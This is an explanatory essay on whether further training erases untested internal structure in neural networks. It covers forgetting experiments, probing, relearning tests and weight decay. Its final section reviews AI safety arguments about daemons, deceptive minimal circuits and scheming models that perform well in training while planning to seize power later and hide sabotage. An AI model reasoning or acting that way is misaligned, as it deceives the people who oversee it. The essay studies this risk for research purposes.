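# Does training remove internal structure that evaluations cannot see?

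## What the question means and how it can be tested

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Its developers train and test it on a limited set of behaviours, but it also acquires abilities and internal representations that the tests don't measure. For example, a chatbot tested only on English questions may also be able to answer in French, or have a habit that appears only on rare inputs. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety want to know what further training does to this untested structure. A long record of good scores is some evidence about the whole network if training tends to remove such structure, but if training leaves it in place, the scores are evidence only about the behaviours tested.

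### Networks, training and scores

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units called neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a strength, called its weight, and a large language model has billions of weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

The loss is a number for how bad the mistakes are. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and its usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that really came next. The loss is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves all the weights a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

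θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss on a small batch of examples, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size, or learning rate. Because each batch is a random sample, each step contains some noise.

Developers apply this procedure in stages. Pretraining runs it on a large, varied body of text and produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a reward scores them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Pruning instead deletes weights or neurons that seem to contribute little, usually to make the network smaller. The term "optimization pressure" covers all of these methods, since each changes a network according to a score.

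An evaluation is a set of inputs with a scoring rule, and a fixed evaluation is one that stays the same while the network changes. Running it does not change the network. Its score affects the final network only if training uses it directly, as the loss or the reward, or if developers use it to decide which version to keep or whether to train further. Developers save copies of a network during training, known as checkpoints, and often keep the one that scores best. *PragReST* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to teach models about implied meaning, saved a checkpoint at every step, graded them all on the same questions and picked the highest scorer. Less formally, developers typically alternate between further training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

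Choosing between checkpoints applies optimization pressure, though much less than gradient descent does. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that a checkpoint picked for its score on a finite set of items can look better on those items than on new ones. But picking one checkpoint out of a thousand conveys at most about ten bits of information (log₂ 1000 ≈ 10), whereas a gradient supplies a direction for every weight at every step. The choice is also limited to networks that training has already produced.

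### Where a skill sits inside a network

For any input, each neuron produces a number, its activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, defines a feature as a structure in the space of these activations, often a direction, that both predicts a concept and influences behaviour connected with it. Features seldom line up with single neurons. Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer holds many more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, so one neuron takes part in several unrelated features. The hypothesis is not settled for large language models, but neurons that respond to unrelated concepts are common. They matter here because an update meant for one feature can disturb another that shares its neurons. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation,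 such as matching a verb to its subject.

A simple case makes the question concrete. Take a language model that has learned English and French, and suppose that from now on its developers train and test it only in English. What becomes of its French? (Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, have run this experiment.)

A model's French consists of several things in different places. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) examined models trained on different mixtures of languages and found that the early and late layers were mostly specific to one language, while the middle layers were shared. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) likewise found that in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, neurons encoding the language of a prompt were most numerous in the final layers, with neurons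 for concepts such as "big" or "hot" in the early and middle ones. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) studied subject–verb agreement across 29 languages and found that models reuse some, but not all, of the same circuitry. Training on English therefore continues to use much of what the model uses for French, and there is no reason to expect it to affect all of the model's French in the same way.

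### Three ways to be invisible

Unmeasured structure is anything inside the network that does not affect its score on the fixed evaluation. Structure can go unmeasured in three ways.

Some structure is dormant because the test inputs never activate it. For example, features that recognise French verb endings stay inactive on English text, but a single French question in the evaluation would activate them.

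Other structure is idle, meaning that the test inputs activate it but it doesn't affect the score. For example, a model reading "the cat sleeps" might compute that the French word for cat is masculine and never use that fact. Networks do contain such unused structure. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers built training data that made a linguistic property useless for the task, yet they could still decode the property from the trained network.

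The remaining possibility concerns how the model reaches an answer. When asked in English for the opposite of "small", it may use a concept of size that it also uses in French, or it may have memorised the English word pair. It gives the same answer either way, and the difference shows only on other inputs. Barez and colleagues stress that two networks with identical input–output behaviour can implement very different computations. A test of answers cannot tell such networks apart.

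How much structure an evaluation misses also depends on the scoring rule. A count of right answers ignores any change too small to flip an answer, while the loss responds to slight shifts in probability. Even English-only training pushes directly against producing French. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, so each step that raises the probability of the English word lowers the probability of the others, including French words. This training puts no comparable direct pressure on the mechanisms for understanding French.

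### What can become of the French

Erasure, the most complete loss, removes the internal representation. Prompts and probes can't recover the ability, and retraining restores it no faster than learning it from scratch. Under suppression, a model may stop writing French, for example, but keep the representation it used to do so. Erasure and suppression can look identical in the model's outputs.

French may also decay slowly. One cause is drift, in which noise in the updates moves the weights in no particular direction. Weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can speed the loss. Another cause is interference from the new task. In *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning*, Zhang, Dou and Wu (2022) trained a small network on a sequence of artificial tasks that alternated between two sets of underlying features. The learned features moved closer to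 the true ones whenever a task used them and away whenever it did not. The damage was partial, with similarity to the true features levelling off at around 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The model's French may instead stay the same, if the updates happen not to change the weights it depends on. It may even improve, since better circuits for concepts and shared grammar would help with French as well as English. A model could plausibly lose its ability to spell in French while getting better at following a French argument.

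### Telling the fates apart

Prompting is the easiest test. If a model continues a French opening in French, it has the ability to write French. If it doesn't, that is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because behavioural tests can confirm that a network has a capability but not that it lacks one. Luo and colleagues showed this with an artificial grammar in which every symbol has several equivalent spellings. They pretrained a model on all the spellings, fine-tuned it on text that used only half of them, and then gave it openings that contained the dropped ones. For a long stretch of training, the model interpreted those openings correctly but continued almost entirely in the spellings used in fine-tuning. A tester who only checked whether the dropped spellings appeared in the output would have wrongly concluded that the model no longer knew them.

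A probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the network's internal activations, such as whether a French noun is singular or plural. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on randomly chosen answers to make it forget particular skills. On some tasks its accuracy on fresh questions fell to roughly chance, but a probe could still identify the correct answers about as well as before, which is suppression by the definition above.

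However, a probe's result can be misleading whether the probe succeeds or fails. Belinkov points out that a probe can extract a good deal of information even from the activations of a network with random weights, and that a powerful probe may simply memorise its training examples. To check for these problems, researchers can run the same probe on a randomised network, or shuffle the labels and subtract the accuracy the probe reaches on this meaningless task. Neither check shows that the network itself uses the information. A probe may also fail only because it is too simple for the form in which the network stores the property.

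A probe might also learn the missing skill by itself, so Luo and colleagues fitted it on the kept spellings and tested it on the dropped ones. The equivalent for French would be to fit a probe for some meaning on English sentences and test it on French ones. A high score would mean that the network still represents the two languages in the same way. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the network might still represent French, but differently from English.

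To find out whether the network uses what a probe finds, researchers intervene on the activations. Amnesic probing removes the probe's direction *w* from an activation vector *h*,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and checks whether behaviour suffers. Activation patching copies the relevant component from one input's activations into another's and checks whether the output follows. For a silent language the natural experiment is to turn up the features that select the output language. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), interventions on a small set of features in the final layers can reliably suppress one language and make a model answer in another, whatever the language of the prompt. If fluent French came out of the English-trained model this way, erasure would be ruled out. If nothing came out, the experimenter might have chosen the wrong layer. Amnesic probing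 has a similar gap, which Barez and colleagues note: behaviour can survive the removal because a redundant copy takes over, and the removal itself can leave traces behind or damage neighbouring concepts.

The relearning test briefly retrains the network on the lost ability and compares its learning speed with that of a network that never had the ability. The idea comes from the study of human memory, where faster relearning reveals traces of memory that recall tests miss. A network that learned French and then trained on English for months will pick up French faster than an untrained one, even if all its French is gone, because the two languages share concepts and grammar. It should therefore be compared with a network that had the same English training but never saw French.

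*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) uses closely matched controls of this kind. Zhou invented 576 facts and trained copies of one small language model differently. Some learned a fact, some saw the same names and answers without the link between them, and some learned a wrong answer to the same question. After further training on unrelated facts, the copies that had once learned a fact relearned it faster than the copies that had seen only its parts learned it. Having learned a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage. The saving was modest, about 18% fewer updates than for facts the model had never seen, and the facts were only partly forgotten when relearning began. Despite these limits, a claim about French would need this sort of control, because it separates the effect of having learned the lost item from familiarity with everything around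 it.

The retraining text matters as much as the comparison network. If it contains the answers to the final test, the network may just be learning them, so *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrained on paragraphs about a topic that left out the test answers. Even then, the result can depend on wording. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a few updates on text with sentences built like the forgotten ones restored the forgotten material, in a case where many updates on text about the same topic restored none of it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) got opposite results from one edited model, depending on the retraining text. A secret that the edit had removed from the model's outputs came back within one to three steps of training on the secret itself, but not in fifty steps of training on background text, although a probe could read the secret throughout.

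The speed at which a network relearns deleted material can also be misleading on its own. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compared networks that had undergone deletion with networks retrained without the deleted data. After two of the deletion methods, the network recovered the material sooner than the retrained ones did, which suggests that a trace survived. After a third, it also recovered the material within a few passes, but it had already lost all accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep, so its quick recovery was little evidence of a surviving trace.

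Slow relearning does not prove erasure. When Luo and colleagues put the dropped spellings back into the training text, their fine-tuned model relearned the simplest ones more slowly than a blank network learned them, even while its internal representation of them was intact. The fine-tuned model was slower because it first had to undo its suppression of the spellings. A convincing case for erasure therefore needs both slow relearning and a probe that fails to find the structure.

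## What training theory predicts for parts the score ignores

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. If small changes to a weight θᵢ make no difference to the loss on any training example, then ∂L/∂θᵢ = 0, and the update θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · 0 leaves the weight unchanged. The loss alone never removes that weight, however long training continues. The same holds in reinforcement learning, where a weight that does not affect the probability of any output on the training prompts gets an update of zero. If unmeasured structure disappears, the cause must be some other part of the training procedure, or weights that the structure shares with something measured.

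A single neuron shows which kinds of structure this argument covers. Its activation is h = max(0, w·x), where x is the input and w the incoming weights, and it sends the signal vh to the next layer, where v is the outgoing weight. If δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that signal, the gradient is δh for v and, while the neuron is active, δvx for w. A dormant neuron has h = 0 on every training input, so both gradients are zero and it stays intact. An idle neuron, which is active but has v = 0, is less stable. Its incoming weights get no gradient, but v does whenever connecting the neuron would change the loss, so training may put the neuron to use. The argument does not apply to structure that determines how the network reaches its answers, because those weights affect the loss.

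*How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio, 2024) proved a version of this result for irrelevant inputs. For example, in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are zero in every image. The weights attached to those pixels only multiply zeros, so they keep their random starting values unless the developer adds weight decay, which shrinks them exponentially to zero.

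Pixels that vary without helping to identify the digit disturb the output and so raise the loss. In a linear network, whose neurons add up their weighted inputs, each step of gradient descent multiplies the first-layer weights on such a pixel by 1 − ηa·E[x²], where η is the learning rate, E[x²] is the pixel's average squared value, and a measures how strongly later layers use the neuron. If the later layers stop using the neuron first, a falls to zero and the first-layer weights stop shrinking. The pixel then no longer affects the output, but the weights that respond to it remain. Beneventano and colleagues showed that this often happens when every step uses the whole dataset, whereas the noise from small batches can keep the weights shrinking.

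### Weight decay

Weight decay does act on unused weights. In its usual form it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the decay coefficient. After t steps, a weight with no gradient has shrunk to

w_t = (1 − ηλ)^t w₀ ≈ e^(−ηλt) w₀

and its half-life is about 0.693/(ηλ) steps. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, that is about 69,000 steps, and the weight takes about 460,000 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. With a learning rate of 0.000001 the half-life is about 6.9 million steps, so 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would remove only 0.1% of the weight. Luo and colleagues found that when decay was strong enough to act before other causes of loss, their model lost its unused representations after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, as this arithmetic predicts.

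A skill usually depends on several weights in sequence. If a signal passes through unused weights in two layers, its strength is proportional to the product w₂w₁. Weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ per step, so it multiplies the product by (1 − ηλ)² ≈ 1 − 2ηλ. The signal therefore decays twice as fast as either weight, with a half-life of about 35,000 steps in the first example.

Normalization layers, which most modern networks contain, can cancel this effect. They rescale a vector of activations to a fixed overall size, so if decay halves every weight in the layer before, normalization doubles the result. The size of the weights is then a poor guide to what the network can do. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports that decay shrank the weights of two normalized layers much more than those of an output layer without normalization, but shrinking a whole normalized layer does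 not change its output.

Normalization fully cancels the shrinkage only if everything in the vector shrinks together. If, on a French input, some activations come from weights that English training maintains and the rest from weights it never uses, the second group shrinks relative to the first, and normalization doesn't restore the balance. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) explains that weight decay also sets the effective learning rate in normalized layers, because an update of a given size rotates a small weight vector more than a large one.

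The optimizer also affects how quickly unused weights shrink. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's update by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. Developers now usually apply weight decay separately from this division. An older form, L2 regularization, adds the decay term to the gradient first, so the division magnifies it for weights that have almost no other gradient. At a learning rate of 0.0001, an unused weight of 0.02 could lose most of its size in several hundred steps with L2 regularization, compared with tens of thousands when decay is applied separately.

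In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt saw whole features disappear in this way when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With Adam and L2 regularization, about 70% of the features in its convolutional layers were inactive on every training image by the end of training. Applying decay separately from the gradient, at the same strength, left 40% inactive, and training without either left at most 3%. They propose that a feature active on only a few images rarely gets a gradient but decays at every step. Losing so many features did not raise the error rate, which was 10.5% on test images, compared with 11.0% for the classifier trained without decay. Fewer features disappeared on harder tasks, with 47% lost on a task with a hundred classes and none on the much larger ImageNet collection.

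A feature can therefore disappear even though the training data sometimes use it. Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, calculated how often a pattern must recur to survive. In their simplest model each pattern has its own weight. Every appearance closes a fraction η of the gap between that weight and its fully learned value, and every step removes a fraction d of the weight. If the pattern appears with probability p at each step, its average strength settles at

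(1 − d)ηp / (d + (1 − d)ηp)

of the full value. With η = 0.01 and d = 0.00001, a pattern keeps half its strength if it appears about once in a thousand steps, while one that never appears ends at zero. When patterns share weights, the same formula holds for each shared direction, with the combined support of all the patterns that use it in place of p. By this reasoning, continued training on English would maintain the grammar that English and French share, while decay wore away purely French vocabulary.

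### Low rank

The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can pass signals on. *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* (Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with weight decay and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch, produces matrices of low rank. The proof is in an earlier version, *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022).

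The proof splits the current matrix into what remains of the matrix from n steps ago and the sum of the n updates since. In a fully connected layer each example contributes a gradient of rank one, so n updates on batches of B examples have a combined rank of at most nB. Meanwhile the remainder of the old matrix shrinks exponentially as n grows. Once n is large enough to make that remainder negligible, the matrix is close to one whose rank is at most

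B log(2/ε) / (2ηλ)

where ε is the allowed error relative to the size of the matrix. The proof assumes plain SGD with an L2 penalty, and a matrix whose overall size stops changing much from one step to the next. It needs no assumptions about the data, and the bound does not grow with the width of the network.

However, the bound is loose. Galanti and colleagues showed that it can fall below the width of a real network, using a network 10,000 neurons wide, batches of six images and an allowed error of 30% or more. With ηλ = 0.00001, batches of 1,000 examples and an error of 10%, the bound exceeds 100 million, far more than the width of any language model. One step of the proof also fails for Adam, because dividing each entry of a rank-one gradient by a different number can raise its rank.

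Experiments support the tendency more strongly than the theorem does. In several image classifiers, including a small transformer, Galanti and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches all lowered the rank. Without decay, batch size made little difference to the rank. The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also found that stronger decay lowered the rank in several architectures. Performance stayed close to that of the full network when the weaker half of the directions was deleted from every matrix except the last layer's.

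The part of the proof most relevant to unmeasured structure is that old updates decay exponentially. If a skill stopped receiving gradients long ago, it survives only in what is left of those updates, which keeps shrinking. A matrix's rank is less informative about what was lost, because a low-rank matrix may still support untested behaviours through the directions it keeps, and the directions it loses may have carried both measured and unmeasured features.

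### Noise in the updates

Noise can destroy unused structure even without weight decay, for example by making weights drift. Adam takes steps of roughly the learning rate η, however small the gradient is. Over t steps, a gradient with a constant sign moves a weight by about ηt, while one with a random sign moves it by only about η√t. With η = 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.02 takes about 200 steps in the first case and 40,000 in the second. Varying the learning rate can therefore distinguish the two, because the time grows as 1/η for a steady gradient and as 1/η² for noise. Luo and colleagues did this and found 1/η scaling in their model's outputs and 1/η² scaling in its representations. They concluded that the average gradient neither harmed nor preserved the unused representations, and that accumulated noise eventually destroyed them.

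Noise can also drive neurons towards zero. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, start from the fact that training cannot leave certain states. If all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, then with most common activation functions its gradient is zero too, and the neuron never recovers. Two neurons with identical weights get identical updates and stay identical. Close to such a state, the noise is proportional to the remaining distance, and proportional noise has a downward bias: a weight that grows by 10% and then shrinks by 10% ends at 99% of its original value. For a single weight, the condition for collapse to zero is

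L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where L″(0) is the curvature of the loss at zero and D″(0) measures how fast the noise grows with distance from it. D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. When L″(0) is negative, the loss falls as the weight moves away from zero, so the average gradient pushes it outwards. With enough noise the weight collapses anyway. Noise can therefore remove a feature that improves the score, if the improvement is small enough.

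Chen and colleagues looked for this effect in two standard image classifiers and found large groups of neurons with nearly identical weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons, as the theory predicts, but changes in batch size had more complicated effects. They approximate training as a continuous process in their mathematics, and they did not test transformers.

Under SGD, stochastic collapse cannot affect a dormant neuron. The noise that drives collapse comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples, and a neuron with a zero gradient on every example has no such noise. Collapse is most likely to affect features that are active in training but contribute little to the score.

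### Interference through shared weights

Few weights in a large network serve only one purpose, so a zero gradient for a whole skill is an idealisation. For one layer the effect of sharing is easy to calculate. Training on an input x changes the weight matrix by −ηδxᵀ, where δ is now a vector holding the effect on the loss of each of the layer's outputs. For another input x′, the layer's output then changes by

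−ηδ(x·x′)

Training on x changes the response to x′ unless the two are perpendicular, and the change can help or hurt. English and French sentences with the same meaning overlap considerably in a model's middle layers, so English training might well improve the processing of French there. Unrelated features overlap much less, but their overlap is seldom exactly zero. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016.

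Small changes of this kind add up when successive updates point in the same direction. This probably explains the partial damage in Zhang, Dou and Wu's experiment with alternating tasks. Interference is much harder to predict than weight decay because it depends on the particular features and the new task, not just on two settings the developer chooses.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias, the tendency of training to arrive at simple solutions, is a more general but uncertain reason to expect removal. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that researchers define simplicity in several ways that are not equivalent. For example, a function may count as simple because it varies slowly or because it divides its inputs into few regions. Much of the evidence is about the order of learning. According to *Position* (2026), image classifiers first learn how the average image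 differs between classes and only later learn finer statistics. Language models similarly start by learning how common each word is and which words tend to follow one another.

A bias toward simple features could limit unmeasured structure in two ways. A network might never learn complex features when simple ones are enough, or it might learn them and remove them later. Only the second would remove structure that a network already has.

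In the best-known experiment, networks failed to learn a feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined handwritten digits to photographs, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Either half of the image was enough to classify it. When they shuffled the digits between images, the trained networks did no better than chance, but shuffling the photographs made almost no difference. The networks started from random weights, so the experiment does not show that training removes features it built earlier.

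The usual loss helps explain the result. Its gradient with respect to the classifier's output is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the right answer. At the start, *p* is about 0.5. Once the digit alone raises *p* to 0.999, the gradient available for learning about the photograph is 500 times smaller. The 2026 thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* repeated the experiment in rounds, each time preventing the network from reusing the main weight directions it had already learned. After several rounds the network did learn from the photographs, so it had been capable of this from the start.

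A network may also represent a feature that its answers ignore. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) trained networks on similar composite images, then fitted a new classifier to their final activations. When the lower half of the image showed another digit or an item of clothing, the new classifier could identify it accurately, even though the network's own answers depended only on the upper half. When the lower half showed a photograph of a car or truck, the classifier worked well only if the digit in the upper half had been a slightly unreliable guide to the correct answer during training.

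They also took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds, using pictures in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its accuracy on the worst group of test pictures was only 38.4%, but rose to 94% when the background was plain grey. The network had probably learned to recognise birds in pretraining, and further training on a task it could solve from backgrounds did not remove that ability.

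Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, came closer to testing removal. They trained small networks on binary strings in which a complex rule determined the right answer and a simpler rule usually agreed with it. With some kinds of rule, the networks learned both at the same time. Once they had mastered the complex rule, they no longer needed the simple one, but a classifier fitted to the final activations could still recover the simple one. Separate groups of neurons handled the two rules.

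*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes networks that "forget" all but the simple features. However, the features it discusses include random ones present before training, and its mechanism amplifies the simple features without directly removing the others. More data may even favour complex features. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict that a network moves to a more complex feature once the improvement in its predictions outweighs the feature's longer description.

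Most of the evidence for simplicity bias is about what networks learn and in what order. Some very long training runs do remove circuits that memorised the training answers. But these runs usually use weight decay, so they are weak evidence that a preference for simplicity would remove anything by itself.

### From many passes to one

Most of the results on rank and lost features come from image classifiers trained on the same data hundreds of times. Galanti and colleagues made 500 passes in their main experiments, and Mehta and colleagues made 325. Language models usually go through most of their pretraining text about once. The half-life calculation is the same either way, because an unused weight shrinks at every step. Drift doesn't depend on repeated data either, since Luo and colleagues trained on freshly generated examples throughout. Qiu and colleagues also trained on freshly generated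 examples, and their networks retained the unnecessary rule.

Other findings may not apply as readily to language models. Once a classifier has fitted its training images, its gradients become small and little counteracts weight decay. A language model trained on fresh text never predicts it perfectly, so gradients continue to maintain any feature it uses regularly. Language models also use large batches, which should weaken stochastic collapse, but batch size had irregular effects in the image experiments, so this prediction is uncertain.

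The stage of training probably matters more than the number of passes. Half a million pretraining steps at an average learning rate of 0.0001, with a weight decay of 0.1, would shrink an unused weight to 0.7% of its original size. But pretraining text is so varied that few useful features go unused for that long. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset leaves much more of the network unused, but at a learning rate of 0.000001 it hardly erodes those parts, because decay is 100 times slower than at 0.0001 and drift is about 10,000 times slower. In a short fine-tuning run, interference is therefore the most likely cause of damage, because an update large enough to change the measured behaviour also changes whatever else uses the same weights.

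## Arguments from the smallest program that passes the test

AI safety researchers have also studied the question without following the weights through training. They ask what the final program would be like if training found the smallest or fastest one that passes the test. Such a program should contain nothing the test doesn't require. They worry most about a hidden aim. A program might do well on every test only because doing so serves some other goal, and stop doing well when circumstances change. Test scores would not reveal the aim as long as it led to the right answers.

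### Christiano's question

In *Open question* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined searching for an algorithm that had predicted well in the past and relying on it in future. The search might find what he called a daemon, a program that chooses its outputs for their consequences and predicts well only while this suits its goals. He asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates without loops, and its size is the number of gates.

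His intuition was that some smaller circuit would do the same job. Suppose that before each prediction the daemon works out whether to predict well, and on every test case the answer is yes. An engineer could replace the gates that work this out with a constant "yes". The new circuit would be smaller, get the same score and never decide to predict badly, so the original wasn't the smallest.

The same reasoning applies to any gate that a constant could replace without changing the score. The smallest circuit therefore contains no dormant or idle structure. It can still behave unexpectedly on new inputs, because the test doesn't determine how it computes its answers. If two input bits agree in every test case, a circuit that copies the first bit and one that copies the second are equally small and score equally well, but they give different answers when the bits differ.

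A ten-line loop that runs a million times is a short program, but the equivalent circuit is large, because circuits have no loops and need separate gates for each pass. Counting gates therefore penalises extra reasoning in a way that counting lines does not. Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours short programs however long they run. He suspected that they are not a problem when the only criterion is computational efficiency. He thought the question itself had little practical importance, because nearly all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, but he expected that answering it would produce useful concepts.

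He saw two obstacles to a proof. Nobody had a precise definition of a daemon, and a daemon's reasoning might be mixed in with the useful computation. In the extreme case it would be cryptographically scrambled, and no efficient procedure could turn the circuit into a smaller one without the daemon. One reader replied that the smaller circuit only has to exist, whether or not anyone can find it. That is a fair answer to the question as posed, but it doesn't help with training, because gradient descent is itself an efficient procedure and so couldn't remove the daemon in that case either.

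### Tasks that call for an agent

Several replies described tasks for which the smallest circuit would have aims of its own or contain a model of someone who does. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, considered a circuit that had to match humans at leaving descendants in a range of environments. Directly pursuing useful subgoals, such as eating tasty food and making friends, takes much less computation than working out how each action affects the number of descendants. The smallest circuit might therefore pursue the subgoals, and keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer helped. Christiano accepted the point and limited his argument to programs that do their task as a means to some further end.

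Another reader supposed that the task is to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. An accurate circuit has to compute what the opponent would do, so it contains a model of an adversary, and removing that model would make the predictions worse. An opponent who knew which games were for training could exploit this by playing them as a character whose tactics invite the response that leaves the responder most exposed to a counterattack. The smallest accurate circuit would model that character, and anyone relying on its predictions would win the training games but lose the later ones.

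Making a circuit smaller can even give a simulated person more freedom. In one reader's example, a circuit must predict what Christiano would say after thinking for *n* steps, for any *n* up to some maximum. The faithful circuit simulates him step by step and needs extra gates to pick out his answer at step *n*. A circuit that always gives his answer at the final step is smaller. Both circuits pass the test if the simulated Christiano decides not to use the steps after *n* to change his answer to any question that might come up in training. On other questions, the smaller circuit gives him more time to think than the task allows.

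Christiano agreed that any theorem would have to exclude tasks with goal-directed reasoning built into them. That exclusion is large for language models, because they learn to predict text written by people who have aims, some of whom are lying. His argument covers, at most, motives that a program has beyond what its task requires.

### Hubinger's construction

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that selection for small circuits cannot guarantee safety even outside these special cases. The hope was that strong enough selection for speed would remove a deceptive program, because it must spend time checking whether it is still in training. Hubinger's counterargument concerns programs that themselves learn.

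He treats each task T as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each action. A policy π chooses the actions, and V_T(π) is its expected total reward. He counts a policy as deceptive if it behaves deceptively in at least one state. Now take a set 𝒯 of tasks and a threshold B, and let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average reward over the set reaches the threshold:

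(1/|𝒯|) Σ V_T(π) ≥ B

Hubinger assumes that this circuit works by learning, meaning that when given a task, it searches for a good policy and then runs it. This is plausible for tasks such as "classify this image according to these training examples", where the examples change each time. Hubinger also assumes that for at least one task in the set, T_bad, the search finds a deceptive policy.

He then combines the whole set into a single task, T*. Its states are all the states of all the tasks, kept separate. Each episode begins in one of the tasks, chosen at random with equal probability, and never moves to another. Actions and rewards are the same as in the original tasks. A policy's expected reward on T* is therefore its average reward over the set:

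V_T*(π) = (1/|𝒯|) Σ V_T(π)

A circuit reaches B on the combined task T* exactly when it reaches an average of B on the set of tasks, so the smallest circuit that does so is π_learn in both cases. Since the states of T* include those of T_bad, the smallest circuit for T* is deceptive.

The threshold applies to an average, so the circuit can do badly on the troublesome task and still qualify. In a set of 1,000 tasks worth one point each, failing one completely lowers the average by only 0.001.

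A reader pointed out that the proof uses no property specific to deception. It would work for any other description of behaviour, such as "answers in French", and the circuit need not perform a search. The proof shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit with that property. The converse is trivial because a set may contain just one task. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general and said that the details about search were there to make the assumptions plausible. The argument that the smallest circuit can be deceptive therefore depends on those assumptions.

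Another reader doubted that the smallest circuit would learn at all, because selection that removes unnecessary reasoning about deception should also remove unnecessary search and leave only the stored, finished policy. Hubinger answered that storage takes too much space when there are enough tasks. With 100 training examples, each with one of two labels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, or about 10³⁰, and a table would need an entry for each. A learning algorithm handles them all with a fixed amount of computation per task. This rules out lookup tables, but the reader still suspected that a set of good heuristics would beat general search, and nobody in the exchange settled the point.

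If the circuit learns, selecting it for size places no such requirement on the policies it finds. Hubinger called the missing step "forwarding the guarantee" and left open whether another objective could provide it. He considered the example quite natural because it requires only an environment varied enough to call for this kind of learning, and many realistic environments could be that varied.

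### The costs and savings of scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asked the same kind of question about neural networks. He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for itself or other AIs. He estimated a probability of about 25% that a model would be a schemer if it were trained with standard methods, pursued goals, understood its own situation and was somewhat above human level.

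One reason to expect schemers is that almost any long-term goal could motivate good behaviour in training, so training could settle on a very simple one. A model that aims directly at what its developers reward needs a more specific goal. But a schemer has to reason more. According to Carlsmith, it must work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether it is time to act on that goal openly. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to hide the evidence.

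Carlsmith describes two ways such inefficiencies could affect the outcome of training. In the "contributors to reward" frame, they matter only if they lower the score, which can happen because neurons that do unnecessary reasoning are unavailable for the task. In the "extra criteria" frame, training favours simple or fast networks even when the score is the same. The first frame requires only the ordinary gradient, which can put an idle neuron to use whenever this would lower the loss. The second requires something else, such as weight decay or a general bias toward simplicity.

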